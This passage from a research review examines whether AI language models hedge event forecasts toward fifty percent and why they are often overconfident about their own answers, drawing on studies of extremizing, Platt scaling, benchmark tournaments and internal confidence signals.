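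The second question was whether Wikipedia would still list the swimmer César Cielo as the world record holder in the 50-meter freestyle a month later. o3 reasoned that because the record had stood for 14 years, the chance of someone breaking it in any given week was about 0.13%, so the chance of it surviving the week was above 99%. It then mentioned the opening of the Olympic pool in Paris and a possible change on Wikipedia. To hedge against such unknowns, it wrote, "we shave the probability from 98% to 97%."

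This is a better example, because o3 gave a higher number and then lowered it for a mostly unspecific reason. However, it had calculated the risk for one week, and the question covered a month. At the same weekly rate, the record would have about a 99.4% chance of surviving the month. The month also included the Paris Olympics, and o3 had written that swimmers disproportionately break records at major meets, so a careful forecaster could have arrived at 97% without hedging.

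The reductions in both examples are much smaller than the one from 0.85 to 0.6 that Alur and colleagues describe. If the record's true chance of surviving was 99.4%, forecasting 97% added about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 85% adds 0.0625, about a hundred times as much. The traces show that o3 sometimes lowered a forecast by one or two percentage points, but they are not evidence that it made large reductions.

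### Studies that found overconfidence

Other studies found the opposite error. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of a stock's monthly returns, without naming the company, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They did this for 500 combinations of stock and month. GPT-4o had to give an expected return, a low value that the actual return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The actual return should have landed between the low and high values 80% of the time, but it did so about 69% of the time. A range taken directly from the past returns would have contained it 78% of the time.

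A range that is too narrow amounts to a set of yes-or-no forecasts that are too extreme. GPT-4o's high value implied a 10% chance that the return would exceed it, but returns did so 19% of the time. The low values were nearly right, with 11% of returns falling below them. Chen and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the model's failure to allow for occasional very large gains. Their study therefore shows overconfidence about one kind of outcome and is weak evidence of how GPT-4o would forecast an election.

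The evidence from science is broader. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions built from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. The yes-or-no questions asked whether researchers would achieve a particular result by a given date. Some described the actual result, and others a plausible variation that had not happened. The models answered about half of these questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

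All six were overconfident on these questions, with calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.31. Since their accuracy was near 50%, their average confidence must have been roughly 65% to 80%. Here an answer of 50% would have been an improvement. The questions were not hopeless, however. On 100 events from AI research, human participants answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o got 52.5% with the same evidence. (Wu and colleagues recruited the participants after many of the events had happened, but told them to skip any they recognized.)

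The type of question mattered too. When the models chose among four possible technical approaches, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated, with errors of 0.033 and 0.022. When asked which month a result would appear, all six models tended to answer too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and more than two years for GPT-4o. Those answers were single dates without probabilities, so they show a bias about timing but can't show whether the models hedge toward fifty percent.

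*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were also systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly did worse than a forecaster who always gave the base rate. Models can be far too optimistic about their own success as well. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model gave itself an average chance of 62% of resolving each of 87 mathematical conjectures, but resolved nine.

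One habit could produce both underconfidence and overconfidence. Suppose a model gives about 70% to whichever outcome it favors, however strong the evidence. It will seem to hedge on easy questions, where it is right 95% of the time, and will look overconfident on hard ones, where it is right half the time. This would fit the underconfidence that Halawi and colleagues saw when their system's forecasts were near 0% or 100%, and the overconfidence that Wu and colleagues saw when models were guessing. But the two studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them cannot show that one habit explains both results. A direct test would give one model easy and hard questions with the same prompt.

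### Forecasts in 2026

The gap in accuracy between bots and professionals nearly closed in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten leading bots with those of ten professionals on 99 questions. The table shows the bots' average score relative to the professionals in four tournaments. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

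| Tournament | Questions compared | Bots' relative score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

These scores limit how much the leading bots can have been hedging. The relative score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the professionals had said 85% on every question and been right 85% of the time, the bots would have lost an average of about 15 points per question by saying 60%, or about 3 by saying 75%. On the 63 yes-or-no questions in spring 2026, they lost an average of 2.5 points. That result is hard to reconcile with large, regular hedging, unless the bots had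 better information than the professionals or the professionals were hedging too.

The limit applies to complete systems, whose developers may have corrected the models' forecasts before submitting them. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give different models a standard prompt. At least one of these bots had finished in the top ten in every earlier tournament in the series. In spring 2026 none did, and only one, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20 among 173 bots. So the near-tie with the professionals does not extend to a model with a simple prompt.

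ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, shows a similar trend. An earlier update, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ranked GPT-4.5 as the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. If the superforecasters had stated the true probabilities, a difference of 0.02 would mean that GPT-4.5 missed them by about 14 percentage points (the square root of 0.02), counting errors of every kind. By July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, and a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation, because the superforecasters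 made their predictions in 2024.

Accuracy scores cannot show whether the remaining errors are toward 50% or away from it. If anything, the four current models that Tao and colleagues tested in September 2026 gave forecasts too far from 50%, though the test questions excluded events that were nearly certain according to market odds.

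## Do forecasts improve when they are pushed away from fifty percent?

If a model's forecasts are too close to 50%, stretching them toward 0% or 100% with a fixed formula should improve their scores. Stretching is therefore both a test for hedging and an easy remedy. It improved the scores of several systems built in 2024 and 2025, but it made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse in a 2026 test. These improvements are weaker evidence of hedging than they seem, because developers often average several forecasts before stretching them, and an average can be too close to 50% even when the individual forecasts are not.

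### The formula

To stretch a forecast p, take its log-odds, multiply by a constant a, and convert the result back to a probability. This is the same as calculating

new forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Forecasters call this extremizing when a is above 1. Platt scaling uses the same multiplication and can also add a shift, which moves all forecasts toward "yes" or all toward "no". Alur and colleagues use Platt scaling without a shift as the last step of the AIA Forecaster. They set a to the square root of 3, about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combining the forecasts of several people. Because they borrowed the constant, they did not have to tune it on their own test questions.

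The table shows how three values of *a* change a forecast. The largest, 4.28, turns 0.60 into 0.85, the size of correction that Alur and colleagues say models often need.

| Original forecast | a = 1.73 | a = 2.27 | a = 4.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

The formula also stretches mistaken forecasts. If an event happens, moving its forecast from 0.60 to 0.67 lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.11, but moving a mistaken 0.40 to 0.33 raises it from 0.36 to 0.45. Stretching improves the expected Brier score only when the true frequency of the events is closer to the stretched forecast than to the original. Moving 0.60 to 0.67 therefore helps if such events happen more than about 63% of the time, and moving 0.85 to 0.95 helps if they happen more than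 about 90% of the time. Both thresholds correspond to a calibration slope of roughly 1.3. A forecaster with a slope of 1.1 is slightly underconfident, but multiplying its log-odds by 1.73 would overshoot and make its score worse.

### Where stretching helped

Alur and colleagues tested the formula on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. They ran OpenAI's o3 ten times on each question, with a separate news search each time. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of the ten runs scored 0.1140. Stretching the average with a constant of 1.73 lowered the score to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging gave. Most of the improvement from stretching came from forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, followed by those between 0.2 and 0.4. Alur and colleagues had also tried changing the prompt to reduce hedging, and found this largely ineffective.

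They then fitted the formula to past outcomes instead of borrowing a constant. Using other questions from the same benchmark gave a score of 0.1071. Using the older questions collected by Halawi and colleagues gave 0.1104, so only a little over half of the gain remained. A developer who wants to correct next year's forecasts has only old questions to learn from, so the smaller gain is more realistic.

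Metaculus saw a larger gain when it applied Platt scaling to forecasts that bots had submitted in the first half of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both statistically significant. However, Metaculus had found a bias toward "yes" in its bots the year before, and Platt scaling with a shift corrects that kind of bias as well as hedging, so we cannot tell from the gains alone how much of each there was.

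Recalibration can greatly improve a model's forecasts even if the model was not hedging toward 50%. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given results from related experiments. Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of models without special training, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by 0.077 to 0.102, more than ten times the gain for the AIA Forecaster. These models had a bias toward "no", which the paper calls underconfidence. Half of the hypotheses were true, but the models' probabilities were generally too low, and Platt scaling can correct this by shifting them upward. The models also tended to change their probabilities by more than each new result justified, whereas overly cautious models would have changed them by too little.

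In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that Platt scaling improved their system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions. The corrected score beat the human crowd's 0.0952, but they had not applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. Critics also suspected that the system's searches had returned articles published after the forecast dates. Such leaks could make pushing forecasts away from fifty percent look useful, because a system that has retrieved hints of the outcome may be right more often than its stated probabilities imply. Halawi reported informally that the system's performance did not hold up on a different set of questions.

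### Where it did not help

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) applied Platt scaling to two models' forecasts on ForecastBench questions and got different results. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, the scaling raised the Brier Index by 1.48 points when the model had not seen the crowd's forecast and by 0.72 when it had. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear gain. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). On this scale, the AIA Forecaster gained about 1 point from stretching.

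In the clearest failure, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the log-odds of GPT-5.1's forecasts by 1.73, the same constant that had worked for the AIA Forecaster, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The prompt had told GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging if it had any effect. Alur was a lead author of both this paper and the AIA Forecaster paper, so the failure did not come from a group hostile to the method.

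Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts contradicted each other. They asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that each event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. The two answers should add up to 1, so they measured the squared difference between the sum and 1. Stretching increased the average squared difference by 61%, from 0.047 to 0.076.

If a model's probabilities for a question and its negation sum to 1, they still do after stretching. For example, 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.67 and 0.33. But if the model gives 0.60 to both, stretching raises the total from 1.20 to 1.34, and the squared difference from 1 nearly triples. One of those answers is on the wrong side of 50%, and stretching moves it further in the wrong direction.

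This result limits how much GPT-5.1 could have been hedging, but it doesn't rule out hedging. The score could have worsened even with a calibration slope of 1.1 or 1.2, and a smaller constant might have improved it. A bias toward "yes" may also have hidden some hedging. When Yuan and colleagues instead moved every forecast slightly toward zero, the Brier score improved by 1.2%.

### Why the tests disagree

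The AIA test and the GPT-5.1 test differ in several ways besides the model, so these results may not mean that newer models no longer hedge.

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Forecast they stretched | Average of ten runs | Single run |
| Typical distance of a run from the ten-run average | About 6 points | About 10 points |
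| Brier score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

(An appendix by Yuan and colleagues describes the stretched forecasts as averages, but their starting score is that of the single runs.)

The table's distances are calculated from the benefit of averaging. Averaging ten runs gives a better Brier score than the runs get on average, and the difference is exactly the runs' average squared distance from the averaged forecast. Averaging improved o3's score by 0.0042 and GPT-5.1's by 0.0100, so their distances are the square roots of those numbers, about 0.06 and 0.10.

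Random variation between runs makes individual forecasts too extreme. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 70%, but half the runs give 50% and the other half give 90%. The average is right, but a run that gives 90% is overconfident, and stretching it away from 50% would raise it to 98%. A model could therefore hedge on average and still produce individual forecasts that stretching makes worse.

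GPT-5.1's contradictions suggest that this variation mattered. Averaging ten runs improved its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417 and reduced the average squared difference between a question and its negation by 76%. Stretching the averaged forecasts would match the AIA test most closely, but Yuan and colleagues stretched only single runs.

The results also show no clear trend over time. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues found no benefit from standard recalibration, even though their GPT-4 system averaged six forecasts and showed some underconfidence. Stretching forecasts away from fifty percent later helped o3 and Kimi K2.5 but gave no clear benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests differed too much in their prompts, searches and questions to show whether models have become less prone to hedging.

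### Why an average can be too close to fifty percent

People who combine human forecasts have for years pushed them away from fifty percent, which is called extremizing. Metaculus has published a "Metaculus Prediction" that gives more weight to forecasters with good records and extremizes the result to correct for human biases. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes extremizing as the usual way to correct underconfidence in a simple average or median.

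Baron and colleagues explained in 2014 part of the reason average forecasts can be too close to 50%. Each forecaster has only some of the available information and makes a suitably cautious forecast, but together the forecasters know more than any one of them. Suppose an event starts out as likely as not, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the pieces are independent, the combined odds are 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84%, but the average forecast is still 70%. Each forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, so that events they put at 70% happen 70% of the time, even though events that both put at 70% happen about 84% of the time.

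The right constant in this example is 2, because the combined log-odds are twice those of the average. If the two forecasters had found the same evidence, the right constant would be 1, and stretching their average forecast would make it overconfident. With ten independent pieces of evidence, the constant would be 10. The right amount of stretching therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which is usually unknown.

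Baron and colleagues also described how random errors near 0% and 100% pull an average toward 50%, which may have happened in Halawi and colleagues' system. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, but one forecaster's log-odds are too high and another's are too low by the same amount, so they say 99% and 81%. Their average is 90%. A median largely avoids this problem.

Comparing medians with averages gives a rough idea of how much uneven errors near the ends of the scale matter. On the ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues report that the median forecast from a survey of the public had a Brier score of 0.1450, and the average scored 0.1586. For superforecasters, the scores were 0.1110 and 0.1123. For the ten o3 runs, they were almost the same, at 0.1138 and 0.1140, so uneven errors probably explain little of the gain from stretching o3's forecasts.

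Differences in information may explain more of it. Ten runs of one model share the same training, so they probably differ less in what they know than ten people do. But each o3 run searched separately, and Alur and colleagues found that the runs could follow very different paths. One run might find a recent poll while another found the relevant base rate, and the average would not fully reflect the combined evidence.

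Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Jose (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, derived ways to combine forecasts under several assumptions about the forecasters' information, and found that the best combination is sometimes less extreme than the average. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) criticizes the common practice of averaging first and stretching afterward, because it reveals little except how much stretching was needed. The same criticism applies to tests of language models, where a stretching constant above 1 shows that the combined forecast was too moderate, but not whether each run hedged or the averaging lost information.

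Averaging can also add facts that a single forecaster missed. Stretching a forecast with a fixed formula mostly changes how confident it is, unless the formula includes a large shift. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) recalibrated weaker models one at a time with Platt scaling and compared them with weighted averages of pairs of models. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the best pair in only 2 of 16 comparisons.

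### How much is left for hedging to explain?

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because RLHF can't have caused any hedging in their forecasts. Alur and colleagues took the median forecast for each question, from an average of eight superforecasters, and tried different constants for stretching these medians away from fifty percent. A constant of 1.72 gave the best Brier score, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. So most of the stretching that helped the AI system would also have helped a group of skilled people.

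If combining forecasts accounts for a constant of 1.72 in both cases, then hedging would account for the remaining factor of 2.27 / 1.72, or about 1.32. A model that hedged this much would forecast 79% when its information supported 85%.

However, ten runs of o3 probably share more information than eight people do, so their combined forecast may need less stretching than the superforecasters' does. In that case, hedging would explain more of the 2.27. If hedging explained all of it, the model would forecast 68% when its information supported 85%.

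Even this is well short of the drop from 85% to 60% that Alur and colleagues describe. Correcting that drop would require a constant nearly twice the best value for their own system. Some individual forecasts may be that far off, but the recalibration results do not suggest that errors this large are typical.

Hedging may instead explain none of the difference. Alur and colleagues chose both constants after seeing the outcomes of the same 498 questions, and increasing the AIA Forecaster's constant from 1.73 to 2.27 improved its score only modestly. A different set of questions could easily bring the two constants closer together or reverse their order. The superforecasters might also have been hedging individually, so their constant may reflect more than the effect of combining forecasts.

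Yuan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.1's written reasoning contained information that was missing from its forecasts and that no fixed formula could therefore recover from them. They trained a smaller model to revise those forecasts after reading the probabilities and reasoning for a group of related questions. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. Training on ten runs of the same question, with the reasoning included, improved the score by 8.9%.

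The reasoning therefore contained useful information that the probabilities did not reflect. GPT-5.1 may have found some of this information and failed to use it fully, which would count as hedging if it left the forecast too close to 50%. But the smaller model could also draw on searches from other runs or related questions, which GPT-5.1 had not seen when it made the original forecast.

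## Why are the same models often overconfident about their own answers?

When researchers ask a model how likely its own answer is to be right, its estimate is usually too high. One well-supported explanation is that many models change their stated confidence too little between easy and hard questions, and researchers mostly test them on hard ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models are overconfident and others are not on the same questions.

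Studies of verbalized confidence usually measure overconfidence by subtracting the share of correct answers from the average stated confidence. "Overconfident" here means too high, while for event forecasts it means too far from 50%. The two meanings can conflict when success is unlikely. If a model gives itself a 50% chance of solving a problem and its real chance is 5%, its estimate is overconfident in the first sense because it is 45 points too high, but underconfident in the second because it is too close to 50%.

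### What the 2026 studies found

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favored answers and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

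For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, with four options per question. The questions were split evenly among spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known texts, and facts the models had no way to know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score, 0.367. It stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, and only 55% of its answers were right. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four subjects. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

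Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts. The prompt had told the models that 25% means guessing at random among four options, and they tended to state 25% on these questions. The better models were right far more than 25% of the time. Perhaps the correct options were a little more plausible than the wrong ones, and the models took this into account when choosing an answer but not when stating their confidence. This resembles hedging toward fifty percent, except that here the models state 25% when they don't know.

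In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models descriptions of tasks that require typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a system, and asked for the probability of success before the models began. They averaged five replies per task and compared the result with the success rate over up to 32 attempts. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, by 22 and 38 points. For one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

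GLM-5.2's predictions for individual tasks had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier benchmark. It succeeded in about 73% of attempts, so predicting 73% for every task would have scored slightly better, at about 0.20.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had AI agents answer questions. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models to tell real portraits from generated ones, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked them to name the person who wrote a text. The table shows average stated confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence.

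| Task | Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions as an agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | about +16 |
| Detecting generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 |
| Detecting generated portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 |
| Naming the author | Claude Opus 5.5 | −2.0 |
| Naming the author | GPT-6.1 Sol | +3.0 |
| Naming the author | Gemini 4 Carbon | +6.3 |
| Naming the author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about +38 |

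GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average for portraits, but as an agent it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated the test scores of programs they had written. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. The best models are therefore no longer all overconfident, although large errors remain common.

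### The hundred conjectures

The largest gap between predicted and actual success for a leading model comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions. The conjectures were to come from geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. The model estimated its chance of settling each one on August 12, 2026, and worked on them until September 1.

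The main analysis excluded 13 conjectures. Eight had been solved before the model gave its probabilities, two of them by the model itself while it was making the list. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. The model solved the last two only because the researchers' wording left out conditions that the original problems required. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%, with proofs checked in the proof language Lean. The results were similar on the full list of 100, with an average of 62.4% and 13 problems solved.

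| Stated chance | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Even the model's lowest, most cautious-looking estimates were about ten times too high. For the 42 problems in the first row, it gave an average chance of 52.5% and solved about 5%. Its Brier score on all 87 problems was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and about 0.09 for always saying 10%. Extremizing would have made these probabilities worse by raising them when they needed to come down. With the AIA Forecaster's constant of 1.73, 52.5% becomes 54% and 72% becomes 84%.

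The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 conjectures, and it rates 100 of them at 60% and the other 900 at about 4%. Its average estimate is correct, but a list of the conjectures it rated above 50% would contain only overestimates. The request may also have raised its estimates, since the model had to supply 100 problems with a chance of at least 50%, and it gave nearly half of the 87 a rating just above that minimum. The study is therefore good evidence that the model chose badly, but weaker evidence about how it would rate conjectures chosen by someone else.

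The probabilities may still have been useful for deciding what to work on. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But this figure is uncertain because there were so few successes, and the reported 95% interval, calculated on a slightly larger set, runs from 41% to 91%.

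### Confidence that changes too little with difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in 1977 and that psychologists call the hard-easy effect. If models behave the same way, this could explain why they seem overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others.

Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval to vary only difficulty. They told a model a person's sex and the age the person had reached, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the true probability from US life tables.

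When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while the models' confidence rose by only 46.

Michael and colleagues favor a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy and so varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. This can explain overconfidence without assuming a desire to seem competent. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 40% plus half its true chance of being right. When that chance is 95%, the model states 87.5% and is underconfident. When it is 10%, the model states 45%, which is 35 points too high even though it sounds unsure.

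The effect was much weaker in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows as questions get harder, on a scale where about 1 means that confidence stays the same and 0 means that it falls as much as accuracy does. The average was 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. OpenAI's o3 stated an average confidence of 54.1%, and the true average was 54.2%.

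The hard-easy effect also fits the opposite errors that Halawi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found in event forecasts. Easy questions no longer separate the best models, so tests of verbalized confidence tend to use difficult ones and should show mostly overconfidence.

However, difficulty only partly explains overconfidence. Naming the author of a text is very hard, but Claude Opus 5.5 stated an average confidence of 14.9% and was right 16.9% of the time. In the terminal tests by Suvarna and colleagues, success rates were roughly 10 to 24 points lower on the harder benchmark, but overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. The models' predictions were too high on both benchmarks, but they mostly adjusted for the difference in difficulty.

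### Habitual numbers

Models' stated confidence may change little with question difficulty because they keep giving the same few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of its replies and was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right in 85% of those replies.

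A model that nearly always states 95% will be overconfident on any set of questions where it gets fewer than 95% right.

The habit persisted when Dai and Wang changed the scale. When the lowest allowed number was 60, the models' replies still clustered near the top. On a scale from 0 to 73, more than 70% of each model's replies were still multiples of five. A scale from 0 to 20 worked somewhat better than the usual one. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.74 to 0.79 on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 means the confidence uses all the available information.

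In some tasks, a model's stated confidence seems almost unrelated to whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could match answers to the ages of their authors. Stated confidence varied much more with which model replied than with whether the reply was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 62 out of 100, and its correlation with being right was close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 88, rarely moved far from that, and was slightly higher when the model was wrong.

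That result doesn't hold for every task. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four models on nine benchmarks and compared right and wrong attempts at questions of similar difficulty. The right attempt had the higher stated confidence about 74% of the time. So even a model that uses only a few confidence values can give the higher ones more often when it is right.

None of these studies asked the same models for event forecasts. If models habitually say 95% about their own answers and 60% about events, that habit could explain both the overconfidence and the hedging. Testing this would require collecting both kinds of estimate from the same model.

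### Does the wording matter more than the model?

Different prompts might explain the difference between the two bodies of research. Researchers often tell a forecasting model to act as a careful expert, but ask a question-answering model only for a number at the end. Wording clearly affects the result. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for confidence in three formats and found that the replies varied too much to treat confidence as a stable property of a model.

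Prompt wording seems less able to reverse the direction of an error when the error is large. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. With a differently worded prompt, all five models were still overconfident, and the gap changed by less than 10 points for four of them. Wording may therefore explain why a nearly calibrated model looks slightly overconfident in one study and slightly underconfident in another, but it probably doesn't explain gaps as large as these.

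### Favoring answers in the assistant's turn

Models also report higher confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), using six open models and multiple-choice questions. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 18 points higher for answers in the assistant's part when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points higher when they asked for a phrase, such as "high" or "somewhat low", and converted it to a number.

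The size of the effect varied widely. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B, 11 for GPT-5.2 (the only commercial model tested) and less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also appeared in mathematics problems and questions without answer options.

In the multiple-choice tests, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options in turn in the assistant's part of the conversation and treated it as the model's own answer, even if the model would not have chosen it. The test therefore measures the effect of how an answer is presented, along with a small difference in wording, because the prompts asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. It still suggests a simple remedy, which is to show the model its answer as if the user had written it and then ask for its confidence.

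Presenting an answer as the user's instead of the model's reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers and about 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

A bias toward their own answers could explain why models are overconfident about those answers but not when they forecast events, since a model forecasting an election has not yet given an answer to favor. However, this bias can't explain the overconfidence about terminal tasks or conjectures, because the models in both of those studies gave their probabilities before attempting anything.

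### A better estimate inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that a model can contain a much better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. They studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times and counted how often it was right. Then, just before it began to answer, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They fitted a weighted sum of those activations to predict how often the model would be right. For one Qwen model, the correlation between this internal estimate and the model's actual accuracy was 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

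They fitted a second weighted sum to predict the model's stated confidence. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They also removed the ten directions in the activations that best predicted accuracy, and the remaining activations still predicted stated confidence almost as well as before.

Stated confidence can still be related to accuracy when the weights are perpendicular, because different activations can rise and fall together. When Miao and Ungar looked for the most closely related combinations of the two signals, they found weak correlations of up to 0.40.

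To show that the internal estimate was usable, the researchers adjusted the model's activations while it stated its confidence, by an amount that depended on the estimate for each question. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for a Llama model and from 35.1 to 3.3 for a Mistral model. Because the researchers used records of right and wrong answers to find the estimate, and then pushed the stated number toward it, the result does not show that the models could have given the better numbers unaided.

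When a model was asked to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, its internal directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suggest that reasoning about the problem interferes with the rating. But their prompt asked for the rating first, so the model gave it before writing any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem seems to have been enough to cause the effect.

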